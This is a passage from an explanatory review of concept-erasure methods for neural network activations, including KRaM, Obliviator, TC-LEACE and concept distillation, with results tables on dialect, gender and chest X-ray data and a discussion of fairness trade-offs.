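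**KRaM.** Numeric concepts need a method that recognises degrees of similarity between labels. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, build a table *K* of how similar each pair of labels is. For categories, an entry is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. For numbers, or for labels that are themselves lists of numbers, similarity falls smoothly with distance, so ages 30 and 31 count as nearly the same. A neural network then transforms the activations to maximise

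*R*(*X*′ | *K*) = ½ log<sub>2</sub> det(*I* + (*d* / *nε*²) *X*′*X*′<sup>T</sup> ⊙ *K*)

where the rows of *X*′ are *n* activations with *d* numbers each, *ε* is a permitted error, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Maximising *R* pushes apart the activations of people with similar labels. A penalty keeps the total volume of the activations roughly constant. If the volume grew freely, a curved boundary might still separate the groups, and if it collapsed, all the inputs would look alike.

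Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues check what survives erasure by comparing each input's nearest neighbours before and after. If 6 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours stay the same, it scores 0.6.

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) computes many random cosine functions of an activation, averages the results for each group, and projects out the differences between the averages. This is like equalising the averages in a larger space that includes non-linear features. The method can handle several attributes and their combinations at once, and it needs labels only during fitting.

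The four points show why equal averages in a larger space may not be enough. Suppose the larger space adds the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate. The groups' averages are then (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so the projection deletes the third coordinate. A network can still calculate the product from the original two. KINDER's proof that no later function can recover the attribute assumes an affine model of the data, which real activations may not follow.

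*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) splits a language model's last activations into components, such as 20 main directions of variation, and uses "concept" to mean one of these components rather than *Z*. It estimates how much each component matters for predicting gender and for predicting occupation, then deletes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. This makes the trade-off between removing gender information and keeping occupation information explicit, but the remaining components can still contain information about gender.

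### What non-linear erasure costs

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) track the loss of useful information as erasure proceeds. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of dependence called HSIC, which is zero only if no smooth function of the activation is correlated with any function of *Z*. For the four points, the product has such a correlation, so HSIC is above zero. Obliviator alternates between training a small network to reduce this dependence and rearranging the result so that useful information is easier to keep. It can also use task labels, if available, to select which information to protect.

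Akbari and colleagues measured how much of the attribute remained by training ten classifiers to recover it and reporting the accuracy of the best one. A single classifier can miss information that remains. In one experiment with a simpler eraser, neural networks did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After erasure with the best of the earlier methods, including KRaM, classifiers could still recover the attribute from a fine-tuned BERT with an accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above guessing. After erasure with Obliviator, they did no better than guessing.

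The last part of the erasure took the most time. For biographies encoded with BERT, reducing the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

The effect on fairness depends on how closely the attribute is tied to the task. Akbari and colleagues classified tweets as happy or sad after erasing dialect. They varied the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English, with the opposite share among sad tweets. Each cell below gives sentiment accuracy, then the demographic-parity gap in percentage points. The last three columns show successive stages of erasure, labeled by how accurately a classifier could still recover dialect.

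| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Dialect 75% | Dialect 65% | Dialect 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4%, 10.8 | 75.3%, 6.7 | 74.8%, 2.8 | 74.5%, 2.4 |
| 60% | 75.6%, 22.7 | 74.7%, 10.3 | 72.9%, 3.3 | 69.6%, 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2%, 31.1 | 73.9%, 29.0 | 68.8%, 8.5 | 62.8%, 6.5 |
| 80% | 72.4%, 37.5 | 70.4%, 22.9 | 64.1%, 2.0 | 57.8%, 6.7 |

When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, erasure removed more than three quarters of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In the most skewed data, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, to not far above guessing. Complete independence from *Z* would bring the gap to zero, but a step towards independence can widen it. In the most skewed row, the gap was smallest at the 65% stage and then grew from 2.0 to 6.7 points.

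### What remains within each task label

When the attribute and the task are related, removing the attribute from the population as a whole can leave it detectable among people with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage. In its main example, a hospital shares the activations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but doesn't want to reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. In the paper's data, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

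Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for images without one, whether or not they show a tube. The average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. If erasure keeps the distance between the two diagnoses, it has to lower the scores of images with a tube by 0.77 relative to those without.

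| Average score | No tube | Tube, before erasure | Tube, after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| All images | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can now tell from the score whether the patient has a tube. A treated pneumothorax (0.23) is also hard to tell from an untreated patient without a pneumothorax (0). He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever *Z* and the task label are associated. No activations can then linearly guard *Z* both overall and within each label while keeping a linear signal for the task. Perfect non-linear erasure has the same problem, because activations that are independent of *Z* but still informative about the task must depend on *Z* within at least one label.

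Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the difference between the tube and no-tube averages separately within each diagnosis. It combines both corrections into one map, so the hospital can apply it to new images without knowing their diagnoses. The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
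| Detect pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE's result would have passed two common checks, neither of which tests for tubes among cases with the same diagnosis. A linear classifier for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees. A stronger attacker that wasn't given the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from predicting tubes with the diagnosis alone.

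TC-LEACE kept much more of the linear signal for pneumothorax, but it hid the tube no better than LEACE. Much of the remaining information about the tube was non-linear. After LEACE, a logistic regression given the diagnosis reached only 0.606, so the conflict between linear conditions explains only part of the leakage. The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, TC-LEACE's advantage was clear only for strongly associated pairs, and the planned test over all pairs was not significant after correction.

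Another approach is to separate the attribute from the task before erasing it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much harder one concept becomes to predict after LEACE removes another. They then transform the activations to reduce this overlap and apply existing erasers. On average, accuracy for the worst-served group was 21.89 points higher at a similar level of leakage. The transformation can reduce the damage from erasure when a model encodes the attribute and the task along shared directions, but it can't change how often they occur together in the data.

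### Using concept vectors during training

A developer who can retrain the model has another option, which is to leave the attribute in the activations and train the output to ignore it. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, in *Concept Distillation*, add a penalty to the ordinary training loss *L*:

total loss = *L* + *λ* |cos(∇*L*, *v*)|

where *v* is a CAV and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is zero when a tiny step along the CAV doesn't change the loss. Taking the absolute value stops the training from creating the opposite bias. Unlike the squared sensitivity that Pahde and colleagues penalised, the cosine ignores the size of the gradient.

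A biased model may also give a poor CAV, because if every zero in its training pictures is red, it may not distinguish "red" from "zero". Gupta and colleagues therefore first learn a map from the activations of a larger model, trained on many more images, to those of the biased model, and then use the larger model to fit the CAV. They also replace *L* inside the penalty with the distance between a picture's activations and those typical of its class, which lets them apply the penalty at an intermediate layer.

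They tested both changes on handwritten digits whose colours gave a misleading clue to the class. The penalty alone gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy rose to 27% with the typical activations added, 31% with the larger model added, and 51% with both.

*Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024) uses CAVs to find the layers of medical image models that learn race, then retrains the network only up to those layers. The adversarial retraining penalises the model when a second network can predict race from the model's activations. On chest X-rays from outside the training data, the average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the original models and 0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning. For mammograms from a mainly Hispanic population, the average AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

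These averages show that the models worked better on new patients, but determining whether errors became more equal between racial groups would require separate results for each group.

### Whether to erase the attribute at all

Jourdan and colleagues argue that a fair model should be unable to predict a protected attribute, because it can't use information it doesn't have. The argument is strongest when a developer shares activations with people whose purposes are unknown. The developer couldn't test every later use for bias, and the attribute may itself be private.

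A protected attribute can be relevant to the correct answer. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood in men and below 12 in women. A value of 12.5 therefore indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman, so a model that has the blood value but not the sex must get one of them wrong. Dialect can also matter. In African-American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, and a model with all dialect information removed may interpret it as a mistaken form of "he is working".

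Erasure can also be subject to a conflict that Hardt and colleagues described between demographic parity and perfect prediction. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of tweets in two dialects, and 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy but only 20% in the other. Demographic parity requires a classifier to label the same share of both groups happy, so it must misclassify at least 30% of the tweets, even if it could otherwise classify them all correctly.

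Akbari and colleagues are more optimistic about preserving accuracy. When Obliviator removed gender from the biographies' activations in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model than BERT, accuracy for professions fell only mildly. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. This is a good reason to expect erasure to reduce accuracy less in models that encode the attribute and the task more separately. The limit in the tweets example would still apply to any model, because it comes from the labels.

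TC-LEACE avoids that limit because it allows differences between groups that follow from the task label. He and colleagues compare it to equalised odds. Like equalised odds, it preserves any inequality already in the labels, for example when they come from records of past hiring or arrests. The developer therefore has to judge how far to trust the task labels before choosing what to erase.
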